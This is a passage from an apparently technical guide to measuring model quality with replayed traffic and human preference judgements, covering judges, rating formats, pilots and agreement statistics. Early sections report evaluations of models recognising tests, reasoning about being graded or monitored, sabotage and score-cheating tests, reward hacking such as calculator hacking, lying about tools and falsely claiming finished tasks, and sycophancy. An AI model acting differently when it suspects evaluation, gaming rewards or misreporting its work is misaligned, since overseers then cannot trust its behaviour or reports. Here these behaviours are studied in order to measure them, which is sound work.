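- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a database of results that tools had returned in other sessions
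- read-only versions of network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the original ending and the replayed one, in random order, and asked which was real. It chose the replay 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4, with prompts the researchers had tuned over eight rounds, could not tell the endings apart in the second case, but a better judge might, as with the classifiers in the previous section. In the later comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge chose Astra's replayed sessions as real 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was less convincing for the newer model.

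That comparison still showed a clear difference. OpenAI reports that a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. A gap that wide would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the models were equally prone to such actions.

A simulated environment may still favour an agent that works like the old one. The new agent gets real results from the log when it repeats the old agent's commands, but the simulator has to generate more of the results when the agent finds a better route. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session helps less when the new model takes a different path. A team collecting preference pairs from agents should therefore record how many tool results in each pair were real, and check whether the new agent loses more often when few of them were. Both studies were also limited to sessions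 whose code could be recovered.

### Whether models recognise the test

A model may behave differently in a conversation it recognises as a test than it would with a user. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce replies in real, replayed and traditional test conversations, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the first copy's reasoning for passages about how someone would grade or monitor it.

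| Conversations | Called a test when asked | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT traffic | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 29% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| Tests for scheming, such as sabotage | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests that tempt a model to cheat for a higher score | 100% | 76% |

Tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations that the model labeled as tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or doing schoolwork. The AIME row shows that a model that can identify a test when asked may still rarely think about being tested while it works.

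The replayed rates are slightly lower than the real ones. One explanation, from a commenter in an online discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, is that tool errors and other surprises make a model suspect a test even in real use. Replays without realistic tools would contain fewer of these surprises.

The September 2026 results for coding agents are less reassuring. OpenAI found signs that the model suspected a test in its reasoning for 9.6% of Astra's replayed sessions and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. The comparison is imperfect because several models produced the original sessions, and OpenAI considers the 42.6% figure more informative. After OpenAI removed the sessions in which either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But searching a model's reasoning can't detect suspicions that it doesn't put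 into words.

A model might take more care over a prompt that looks like an exam than over a user's hurried question, which is a risk for preference data. OpenAI did not measure whether this happens. The risk applies mainly to prompts that people write for a test. Many of OpenAI's hard prompts come from real traffic, and the company says these do not have this problem. They can therefore be unrepresentative of traffic as a whole without being recognisable as tests.

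### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Researchers outside a company, who cannot replay its private conversations, can use public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to every conversation, then compared each model's rate of misbehaviour in these replies with its rate in ChatGPT after release.

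Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That is some help to an outsider with no other evidence, but the forecasts are wrong too often to settle a close choice between two models.

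Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. When the grader could not see it, the average error for misleading and similar conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post to the study, gives corresponding figures of 3.6 and 4.0 times. These differ from the study's partly because the post also covers GPT-5 and an older model, o3. Replaying WildChat conversations did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in production, so old conversations can expose a new model's faults.

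The public data worked much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, though a few extreme misses probably account for most of that figure. The average of 3.6 covers eight categories, including these six, and a simple average of errors that large would be higher.

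About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user turns, and 3% contain only a greeting. An outsider could reasonably use the sample to collect preference pairs for a general chatbot, after removing the greeting-only conversations or reporting them separately. However, the sample contains almost nothing that would show which of two coding agents people would rather work with.

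## Collecting human preference judgements

Once a team has two replies to each sampled request, people choose between them. The win rate depends on who those people are, what they see and what instructions they follow, so it can be misleading even when the requests are representative.

### Who judges

Most teams choose between crowd workers, subject experts and the product's users. Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, and for everyday requests they may resemble the users. Experts can spot a mistake in a contract or a program that most crowd workers would miss. Users know what they wanted, but many never give an opinion.

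*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers with experts on MultiPref, a public dataset in which two people from each group judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order, because most of the reversals cancelled out. Switching groups changed a model's win rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

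Jha calculates from these shifts that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of switching order when the judges change. At a gap of 2 points, the calculated chance is about 22%. A team that expects a small difference therefore has to decide whose preference it wants to measure. Training is probably even more sensitive to the choice of judges, because a reward model learns from individual pairs.

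Crowd workers and experts may differ more on specialised work. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers sometimes disagreed about whether a reply dismissed or validated someone's feelings, but experts judging the same conversations never did. The experts were more consistent, though a person in distress might not agree with them. A sensible compromise is to choose judges separately for each stratum, for example crowd workers for everyday writing, programmers for code and lawyers for legal drafting.

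### Stored conversations or live chat

Judges can read a stored conversation and compare two replies to its last message, or they can chat with the models themselves. Reading is cheaper and lets the team use the requests it sampled from traffic. But an outsider can only estimate how satisfied the user would have been, according to *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020). A judge who sees only one reply from a model also can't tell whether the model repeats itself or forgets what the user said earlier.

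*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared people's ratings of their own chatbot conversations with ratings by outsiders. In 1,920 conversations, people acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated the conversation. New workers later read and rated the same conversations. The original ratings separated the chatbots clearly and also depended on whether the situation was a happy one. The readers' ratings showed only that one chatbot differed from the rest, and their correlation with the original ratings was 0.32. These were early chatbots and the people talking to them were acting, so the gap for real users of current models could be larger or smaller.

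A different weakness of live chat is that recruited people write the requests. Visitors to *compar:IA* (2026), a French government website, enter a prompt, compare two unnamed models over as many turns as they like and learn the models' names after giving feedback. Less than 6% of their queries use the site's suggested prompts, but the people writing the rest came to the site to compare models.

For a release decision, the main win rate should come from stored production requests. A few dozen live chats can also reveal faults that take several turns to appear. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) combined the two methods this way, with 100 free conversations of at least 14 turns for each model. Live judges can rate every reply or only the finished conversation, and *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares the two. Rating every reply shows where a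 conversation went wrong, while rating at the end lets judges account for repetition.

In a live chat, the person who writes a request usually judges the replies too. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) argues that tests of interactive use should reflect this first-person view. However, people may prefer whichever reply flatters them. Lambert therefore asks whether someone else should judge, a question he says the researcher John Schulman inspired. He also points out that separate judges make long conversations impractical, because the conversation has to continue in real time.

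There is some evidence for the worry about flattery. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that people judging conversations they had taken part in gave higher ratings to more sycophantic models, even after accounting for length. The experiment did not test whether people outside the conversation resist flattery any better. With sampled traffic, someone other than the user usually has to judge, because the user has gone.

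### Answer formats

Judges can compare two outputs or give each a separate score. Comparisons usually produce more consistent rankings. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' rankings scored 0.795 when they came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings of 1 to 5. The experts made 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of each.

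Comparisons can't show whether either output is good, though, so the team can ask one extra question, such as whether the better reply is good enough to send to a customer.

Separate ratings can also hide small differences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of answers. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the comparisons still showed a preference in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences may be due to chance, because they collected three to five judgements per pair and kept the three most similar. If five people with no preference each guess which answer is slightly better, at least three of them must guess the same way.

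Wang and colleagues offered no tie option because they wanted judges to look closely instead of avoiding a choice. When judges had a tie option in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), they chose "about the same" in 22% of ratings.

Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer answer A, 10 prefer B and 30 see no difference. If those 30 have to choose and guess at random, the result will be about 75 to 25. The win rate is also 75% if each tie counts as half a win, so forcing a choice adds noise to an evaluation but no bias. Forced choices matter more in training, because the resulting data look the same as if 25 people really preferred B. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forced choices therefore distort a reward model's estimate of how strongly people prefer one answer, assuming that people who see no difference guess at random.

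A graded scale, from "much better" through "slightly better" to a tie, records how strong a preference is. Developers have often reduced these grades to a binary choice for training, but when Wang and colleagues gave stronger preferences more weight, their reward model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 91.5% to 92.7%.

Strong preferences may also be more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. This is reasonable for reward models, but excluding the "slightly better" pairs from a release decision could hide a small improvement that affects most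 requests.

A five-point scale with a tie in the middle is a good default because it records how strongly raters prefer one output over the other. The team can ignore this information later but can't recover it if raters were never asked.

### Choosing the two outputs

For a release decision, each pair has one reply from the current model and one from the new model. The team should keep every pair, even those with almost identical replies, because leaving those out would exaggerate the difference that users will notice.

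For training, the team can draw both outputs from the model being trained, which keeps the data on-policy, or draw them from different models, which gives more contrast. With pairs from different models, though, a reward model may learn to recognise the better model's style instead of the better answer.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison is most informative when the two outputs are similar in quality, which is a reason to choose such pairs. If p is the probability that output A wins, the information a comparison gives about the difference in scores is proportional to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when A wins 95% of the time, so an even match is about five times as informative.

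The most useful training pairs contain responses that are about equally good but different, such as one holiday plan that saves money and one that saves time. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) reports many pairs in existing datasets in which one response paraphrases the other, and a choice between paraphrases teaches a model almost nothing. Pairing a strong model with a weak one doesn't guarantee an easy choice. In Jha's data, the majority verdict of crowd workers differed from that of experts on about half of the pairs, however far apart the two models were in overall quality.

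Some training pairs don't need a judge. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A developer can generate one poem from the full request and another from the request without the "g" rule, then label the first as the preferred answer to the full request.

### Order, names and length

The software should randomise which model's reply appears first, so that if judges favour one position, neither model benefits consistently. The software should also hide the models' names and show both complete replies at the same time, because speed affects people's opinions. Lambert notes that users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly.

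Length is harder to deal with. In PRISM-X, each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. At those odds, a reply 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would be chosen 61% of the time. The longer replies may also have contained more useful information, so the figure doesn't measure only a bias towards length.

Matching the lengths makes sense for training pairs if the team doesn't want its model to become wordier. PRISM, the dataset PRISM-X builds on, told its models to keep replies under 50 words. For a release decision, however, judges should see replies at the length users will get. The team can then calculate a second win rate from only the pairs with similar lengths. If the new model wins 58% of all comparisons but only 50% of the similar-length ones, its advantage probably comes from longer replies.

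### What a written guideline must settle

Suppose a user writes, "My gran left me her cast-iron pan and it's gone rusty. Is it ruined?" One model warmly offers condolences, but wrongly warns that nobody can safely cook in a pan that has rusted and suggests hanging it on the wall as a reminder of her. The other gives a curt but correct answer: "No. Scrub it, dry it, oil it and bake it for an hour."

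In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had judges consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Length and complexity could only break ties. If one answer was entirely correct and the other contained a major mistake, judges were to call the correct one "much better", even if it was curt.

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, judges chose the system that the user would find more satisfying. They considered helpfulness, tone, responsiveness, clarity and fit with the user's way of communicating, but not whether the system completed the task. The warm reply would probably win under this guideline, because the user would be quite pleased with it until they learned about rust. The guideline suited a study of conversational style, but a developer who used it to collect training data for a general assistant could teach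 the model to comfort people with false information.

Both guidelines also depend on what judges know. A judge who has never owned a cast-iron pan may believe the first reply. HelpSteer3's judges could use a search engine but not a language model. A guideline should state such rules and allow judges enough time to check the replies.

HelpSteer3's guideline also settles several less obvious conflicts:

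- **Several small mistakes against one large one.** Judges weigh the effect of the mistakes instead of counting them. If a user asks who won Euro 2024, a reply that names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong beats one that names England and gets both right.
- **A question in reply.** Asking the user to clarify can be the best response.
- **Two replies that seem equal.** Judges slightly prefer the shorter one.
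- **Two very bad replies.** Judges mark neither as valid.

If the guideline doesn't settle a conflict, the model won't learn that people disagree about it. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favour one answer about as strongly when judges disagree as when they agree.

The criteria a guideline adds can also affect the trained model. The people who judged code for HelpSteer3 considered comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their judgements chose the correct program in just 54.8% of pairs on a test where style didn't count. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mismatch in criteria is the reason.

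### HelpSteer3-Preference as an open dataset

Few companies publish human preference data. Lambert describes NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent preference datasets released for models. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took general and scientific prompts from WildChat. They took programming and non-English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had volunteered by April 2023. Each prompt was answered by two different models from a group of 17 that were popular in August 2024.

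In longer conversations, Wang and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with new ones from their own group of models. A follow-up such as "make the second point shorter" could then refer to a point that no longer existed. They read roughly 100 of these conversations and found that such problems were rare.

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions served as judges. Scale AI managed the judges for general, scientific and programming requests, and another company, Translated, managed those for requests in other languages. Judges of scientific answers needed a relevant degree, and judges of code needed work experience in software engineering.

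Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale without ties. Wang and colleagues removed a pair if anyone had marked both replies as invalid. They then kept the three most similar judgements and dropped the pair if these were more than two points apart. The final dataset has 40,476 pairs, of which 46% are general, 22% programming, 20% multilingual and 12% scientific. As with HelpSteer2, keeping only the three closest judgements overstates how much people agreed.

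Wang and colleagues used a reward model trained on the English parts of the data to raise a Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts graded by a model, from 62.4 to 87.0. But the reward model did not follow the guideline's rule about length. It chose the correct reply in 84.6% of test pairs when both replies were concise, but in only 59.8% when the wrong reply was longer.

The dataset is a poor substitute for a company's own traffic. Judges skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice, requests that needed an attached file, and questions about events after July 2024. The conversation before the two replies averaged about 2,600 characters, or perhaps 650 tokens in English, roughly a tenth of the average input on OpenRouter in late 2025.

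### How a pilot misleads

A pilot can go well because the vendor chose unusually good people for it. Lambert reports that vendors often discount the first batches to win customers, and a vendor hoping for a large contract also has a reason to assign its best staff. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) used very selective entry criteria, trained the workers and gave them a short exam. Agreement was 73.2%, compared with 57.3% in an earlier round of comparisons. Selection was probably not the only reason for the difference, but a vendor can't be as selective when it needs 400 people by next month as when it needs ten.

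Ordinary platform qualifications don't screen out all unacceptable work. Svikhnushina and Pu admitted only workers who had completed 10,000 approved tasks with a 98% approval rate, and still had to reject 244 of 964 assignments.

Easy items have a similar effect. Suppose judges agree on 90% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones. If 70% of the pilot is easy, agreement will be 82.5%. If only 30% of production requests are easy, it will fall to 72.5% in the full run, even with the same judges.

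Close supervision hides gaps in the guideline. In a pilot with ten judges, a project manager can answer every question the same afternoon, but the answers often stay in a chat channel, and the hundreds of people who join later never see them.

A pilot with one vendor may not predict another vendor's work. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's judges tended to express clear preferences, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their judges differently, or that the multilingual prompts Translated judged were easier. A team choosing between vendors should have both judge some of the same pairs.

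### A pilot that predicts the full run

A useful pilot copies the full run on a small scale. For example, 30 judges could each compare 30 pairs, so that 300 requests receive three judgements each.

The team should draw the requests at random from the production-representative set, including the long and tedious ones. The vendor should list everyone who will work on the full run, and the team should pick the 30 judges at random from that list. The judges should have the same pay, time limits and supervision as they will have in the full run.

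A few days afterwards, each judge sees ten of the pairs again, without warning and with the replies in the opposite order, which gives 300 repeats. Before the pilot starts, the team sets a pass mark, such as judges choosing the same reply in at least 70% of repeats. With that mark, the pilot has only about a 2% chance of failing if the true rate is 75%, and about a 3.5% chance of passing if it is 65%. Both risks are somewhat higher in practice, because one careless judge affects ten repeats.

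The team should also set limits on the share of unusable judgements and the time judges take. If the pilot does not meet a limit, the team can revise the guideline, but it should then run another pilot with new requests and different judges. Otherwise the second pilot will mainly measure how well the judges remember their corrections. The win rate from 300 requests has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so the pilot can show that the process works, but not which of two similar models is better.

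The team should include some of the pilot's pairs in the first batch of the full run without marking them. If the new judges are much less consistent on these pairs than the pilot judges were, the pilot's estimate of consistency was too high.

In the six-week contract Lambert describes, the buyer hopes to see the data improving its model by week 4 or 5. The training software needs to be ready when the first batch arrives, or the buyer will learn too late what to ask the vendor to change. Lambert warns that inexperienced teams can end up paying for comparisons of outputs from models they have lost confidence in. Pausing is difficult because vendors schedule their staff weeks or months ahead, so the team should either finish the pilot before signing or negotiate a right to stop.

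The budget should allow for discarded data throughout collection, not only in the early batches. HelpSteer2's filters removed about 30% of pairs before training, so each usable pair cost roughly 1.4 times the price of a pair. Those filters drop pairs on which judges disagree or their judgements average out to a tie. Using them in an evaluation would bias the win rate, so there the team should discard judgements only for reasons unrelated to the result, such as a failed attention check.

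### PRISM-X: can simulated users replace people?

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a language model could substitute for human judges. In 2025 they invited back people who had given preferences for PRISM two years earlier, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part. Each participant chatted with four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and two were versions fine-tuned on PRISM preferences, one for everybody and one adapted to the individual. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

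Participants completed four rounds, one each on a subject of their choice, their values, a controversy and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they picked the best first reply, talked to all four models for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographic details and their own statements about their values and how AI should behave. In one version it ranked the participant's conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations and ranked those.

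| | People | GPT-4o reading human chats | GPT-4o in its own chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the participant's favourite model | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Ranked the first model shown as best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the last model shown as best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Guessing would give 25% in every row. The 68.8% is how often participants gave their highest rating to the same conversation they ranked first. They did both in one sitting, and would probably agree with themselves less often on another day, so the simulation may be closer to the achievable limit than the table suggests.

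The simulation did much better on the overall order of the models. People preferred the two fine-tuned models, then the ordinary one, then the one with the description in its prompt. GPT-4o reproduced this order exactly from its own conversations, and swapped only the top two when it read the human ones. However, this was an easy test because the four models differed fairly clearly. GPT-4o also strongly preferred the first position, which would have distorted the overall order if Kirk and colleagues had not randomised the positions.

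GPT-4o differed most from the participants in the messages it wrote. It favoured general policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while only the participants raised abortion or immigration to the UK. Its messages were polished and wordy, and the models it talked to became more sycophantic and opinionated than they were with people. A team that replaced its users with this simulation would therefore change both the requests its models receive and who judges the responses.

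Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a simple method with a model that was no longer the newest, so better simulators may come closer. For now, simulated judges are reasonable for narrowing a dozen candidate models to three, but not for labelling individual training pairs. The savings can also be small, since paying all 530 participants £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes each comes to about £5,500.

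## Checking that the judgements are sound

A cheap first check on how far the judgements can be trusted is to have two people independently judge some of the same pairs. If they often disagree, the judgements are noisy or people want different things. Frequent agreement is more reassuring, but they may share a bias, such as a liking for long replies.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges choose the same output. Suppose two people each judge 200 pairs:

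| | Judge 2 prefers new model | Judge 2 prefers old model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1 prefers new model** | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| **Judge 1 prefers old model** | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

They agree on 150 pairs, or 75%. That sounds good until one remembers that two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by measuring how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the judges cover:

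kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each judge prefers the new model on half the pairs, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.25/0.5, which is only 0.5.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is how often two judgements drawn at random from the whole collection would differ. The table contains 400 judgements, 200 for each model, so expected disagreement is 2 × 200 × 200 / (400 × 399) = 0.501, and alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.501 = 0.501. The two measures are nearly equal here, but alpha also works when many judges share the pairs and some skip a few. It can also count small disagreements less than large ones. On a five-point scale with squared distances, "much better" against "slightly better" for the same model counts as 1, while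 "much better" for opposite models counts as 16.

Both measures depend on how the team records the choices. Suppose the judges still agree on 75% of pairs, but each prefers the new model on 85% of them. If the team records each choice as "new" or "old", chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to 0.02. If the team records "left" or "right" instead, and the software randomised the order, each judge chooses "left" about half the time and the same judgements give a kappa of about 0.5. The left-right labels show whether judges can tell which reply is better, which is usually what the team wants to know, while the new-old labels show whether they agree about which requests the new model handles badly. A published kappa should come with the raw agreement and the labels used to calculate it.

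### What noise does to a win rate

Agreement also gives an estimate of how often judges are right, if one assumes that each pair has an underlying preference and that judges miss it independently. Let q be the probability that a judge matches the underlying preference. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree 73% of the time, about the rate in the vaccine-messaging study mentioned earlier,

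q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 = 0.84

Suppose the underlying preference favours the new model on 60% of requests, and the judges' choices match that preference 84% of the time. The judges will choose the new model on 0.60 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.16, or about 57%, of requests. This noise pulls every win rate about a third of the way towards 50%. Collecting more judgements narrows the margin of error around 57% but does not move the estimate back to 60%. The new model still wins, but a team that has promised to release only above 58% would reject it, even though its underlying win rate is above that threshold.

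A smaller lead is also harder to detect. For evenly balanced choices, the team needs 1/kappa times as many comparisons as it would with perfect judges. At 73% agreement, kappa is 0.46, so the team needs about 2.2 times as many.

The same noise limits how high a reward model can score. Even a perfect model would match single human labels only 84% of the time, and one that scores 80% would match the underlying preference on about 94% of pairs. A score well above 84% is suspicious, because the model may have learned mistakes that the judges share.

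Taking the majority of three judges helps. It is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.93

Collecting several judgements per request is worth paying for when the labels will test a reward model. For a win rate, the money is usually better spent on new requests. With 3,000 judgements, one per request, the 60% model has a lead of 6.8 points over an even split, with a margin of 1.8. With three judges on each of 1,000 requests, the lead is 8.6 points and the margin is 3.1, which is weaker evidence that the model is better. A sensible compromise is to collect one judgement for most requests and a second for a random few hundred, so that the team can estimate agreement.

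### When judges make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, which is unrealistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement. A fluent wrong answer can also fool everybody. The same 73% agreement is therefore compatible with very different levels of accuracy:

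| How 73% agreement could arise | One judge is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, equally likely on every pair | 84% | 93% |
| One pair in ten fools every judge; independent mistakes on the rest | 73% | 82% |
| Judges recognise the better reply on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest | 73% | 73% |

In the last case a third judge only adds a third guess. The 84% is best treated as an upper limit.

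Working conditions can also bias many judgements in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a judge's state may change during annotation and distort the labels. For instance, if all the judges see the pairs in the same order, they may all be tired by the last hundred and start to skim. Giving each judge a different random order prevents tiredness from affecting the same pairs, and the team can compare choices from the beginning and end of a shift. For labels that drift over time, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

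### Error and difference of taste

Two judges who disagree may both be accurately reporting what they like. Blind repeats, like those in the pilot described earlier, can distinguish differences in taste from error, because a judge with settled taste should make the same choice twice.

Suppose judges repeat their own choices 90% of the time but agree with one another only 73% of the time. Let t be the share of pairs on which two judges' settled preferences match. Their answers agree 90% of the time on those pairs and 10% of the time on the others, so

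0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.73

and t is 0.79. These judges really do want different things on about a fifth of pairs, and no amount of extra care will change that. If they repeated their own choices only 73% of the time, t would be 1 and noise alone could account for all the disagreement.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, whose participants rated replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100, presumably because it contained nothing to have an opinion about. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which one could reasonably see as balanced or evasive. Ratings on a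 100-point scale probably vary more than choices between two replies, so preference pairs may well be inconsistent less often.

Repeats don't reveal when a judge is consistently answering the wrong question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass every repeat and still disagree. The team has to ask judges to explain some of their choices, then make the guideline clearer.

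Removing inconsistent judges can change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others. Excluding highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because removing people at random would also change the majority on some prompts where the vote was close. The consistent group may also include people who rated nearly everything close to 100, and their ratings would look consistent even if they hadn't read the prompts. The paper doesn't settle whether this filtering produces a better reward model, so a team that uses it should report results with and without the filtering.

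### Known-answer items and annotator models

A known-answer item is a pair in which one reply is definitely better, for example because the other gives the wrong dose of a medicine. The team mixes these pairs into the ordinary work. If each judge sees 20 of them and the pass mark is 16, someone who guesses has less than a 1% chance of passing, and someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of failing. But someone who is right only 70% of the time still passes nearly a quarter of the time, so 20 items aren't enough to reliably catch judges who read carelessly, though they will catch those who don't read at all.

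Test items with known answers need to look like ordinary work, or judges will take care only over those. Some should pair a confident wrong reply with a plain correct one, since these pairs are the most likely to fool all the judges. Test items can't measure judgement on matters of taste, because a "known answer" about which of two poems is better only tests whether judges share the taste of the team that wrote it.

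Annotator models estimate each judge's accuracy without known answers. The best known is the Dawid-Skene model, which dates from 1979. A program

1. takes the majority choice on each pair as a provisional answer
2. estimates how often each judge matches the provisional answers
3. recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the judges who look more accurate
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

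Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The good judge picks A and the other two pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so A has an 80% probability of being the better reply even though most judges chose B. The model can also give each judge separate error rates for pairs where the first reply is better and pairs where the second is, which helps identify judges who favour the first reply.

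The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each pair has one right answer and that judges make mistakes independently. If most judges like long replies, the model will estimate high accuracy for them and low accuracy for the few who prefer short ones. Several judges copying one chatbot would get even higher estimates, because they would agree almost perfectly. The model is therefore safest for factual or technical judgements, with some known-answer items to check its estimates.

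### Dropping contested pairs

Discarding the pairs on which judges disagree, as HelpSteer2's filters did, makes the remaining labels more accurate. If two judges make mistakes independently and agree on 73% of pairs, about 96% of the pairs they agree on are labelled correctly, compared with 84% of pairs labelled by a single judge.

Dropping the requests that judges disagree on biases the win rate, as mentioned earlier. Suppose judges agree on 70% of requests, and the new model wins 62% of those and 45% of the rest. Its win rate on all requests is about 57%, but a team that drops the contested requests will report 62%.

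Dropping contested pairs from the training data removes careless mistakes, but it also removes requests for advice, humour or political opinion on which users differ. A reward model trained without such pairs gets no examples that teach it to be uncertain about them. Instead of dropping a pair that split three judges two to one, the team can train the reward model to predict a probability of 0.67 that the majority's choice is preferred. The model then learns a small difference in score, which fairly reflects the judges' split.

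### Order, length and formatting

With replies in random order, judges should choose the first one about half the time. A rate of 55% in 1,000 independent judgements is well outside the 3.1-point margin of error and indicates a bias towards the first reply. This bias adds noise even when the order is random, because a judge who always picks the first reply gives each model a win rate of about 50%, regardless of which is better.

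Length and formatting need more work because they can differ systematically between models. The team can fit a logistic regression to the judgements:

log-odds that the new model wins = a + b × (difference in length) + c × (difference in formatting) + d × (1 if shown first, −1 if second)

Here *a* is the new model's advantage when the replies match in length and formatting. If the plain win rate is 58% but *a* corresponds to only 52%, most of the lead is associated with differences in length and formatting. As with the PRISM-X figure for length, this association doesn't prove bias.

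The team can get a clearer answer from an experiment that removes the headings, bullet points and bold type from both replies, leaves the words alone, and shows this version to half of the judges. If the win rate falls from 58% to 52% with 1,000 judgements of each version, the 6-point drop exceeds the margin of error of 4.4 points, so formatting caused some of the lead. The team must then decide whether the judges were wrong to favour the formatting, since headings might help people reading long instructions on a phone. To test the effect of length, an editor can cut the padding from the longer reply without removing any information, and new judges can compare the shortened version with the other reply.

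### Judges who ask a chatbot

If a judge pastes both replies into a chatbot and copies its choice, the team pays for a human judgement but unknowingly gets a model's. Most evidence about how often this happens comes from written work, where chatbot use leaves traces. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarisation task. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) compared answers from before 2022 with answers from after ChatGPT's release in seven survey studies, and found a significant increase in machine-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from people about this concern, though such a survey cannot measure what workers actually do.

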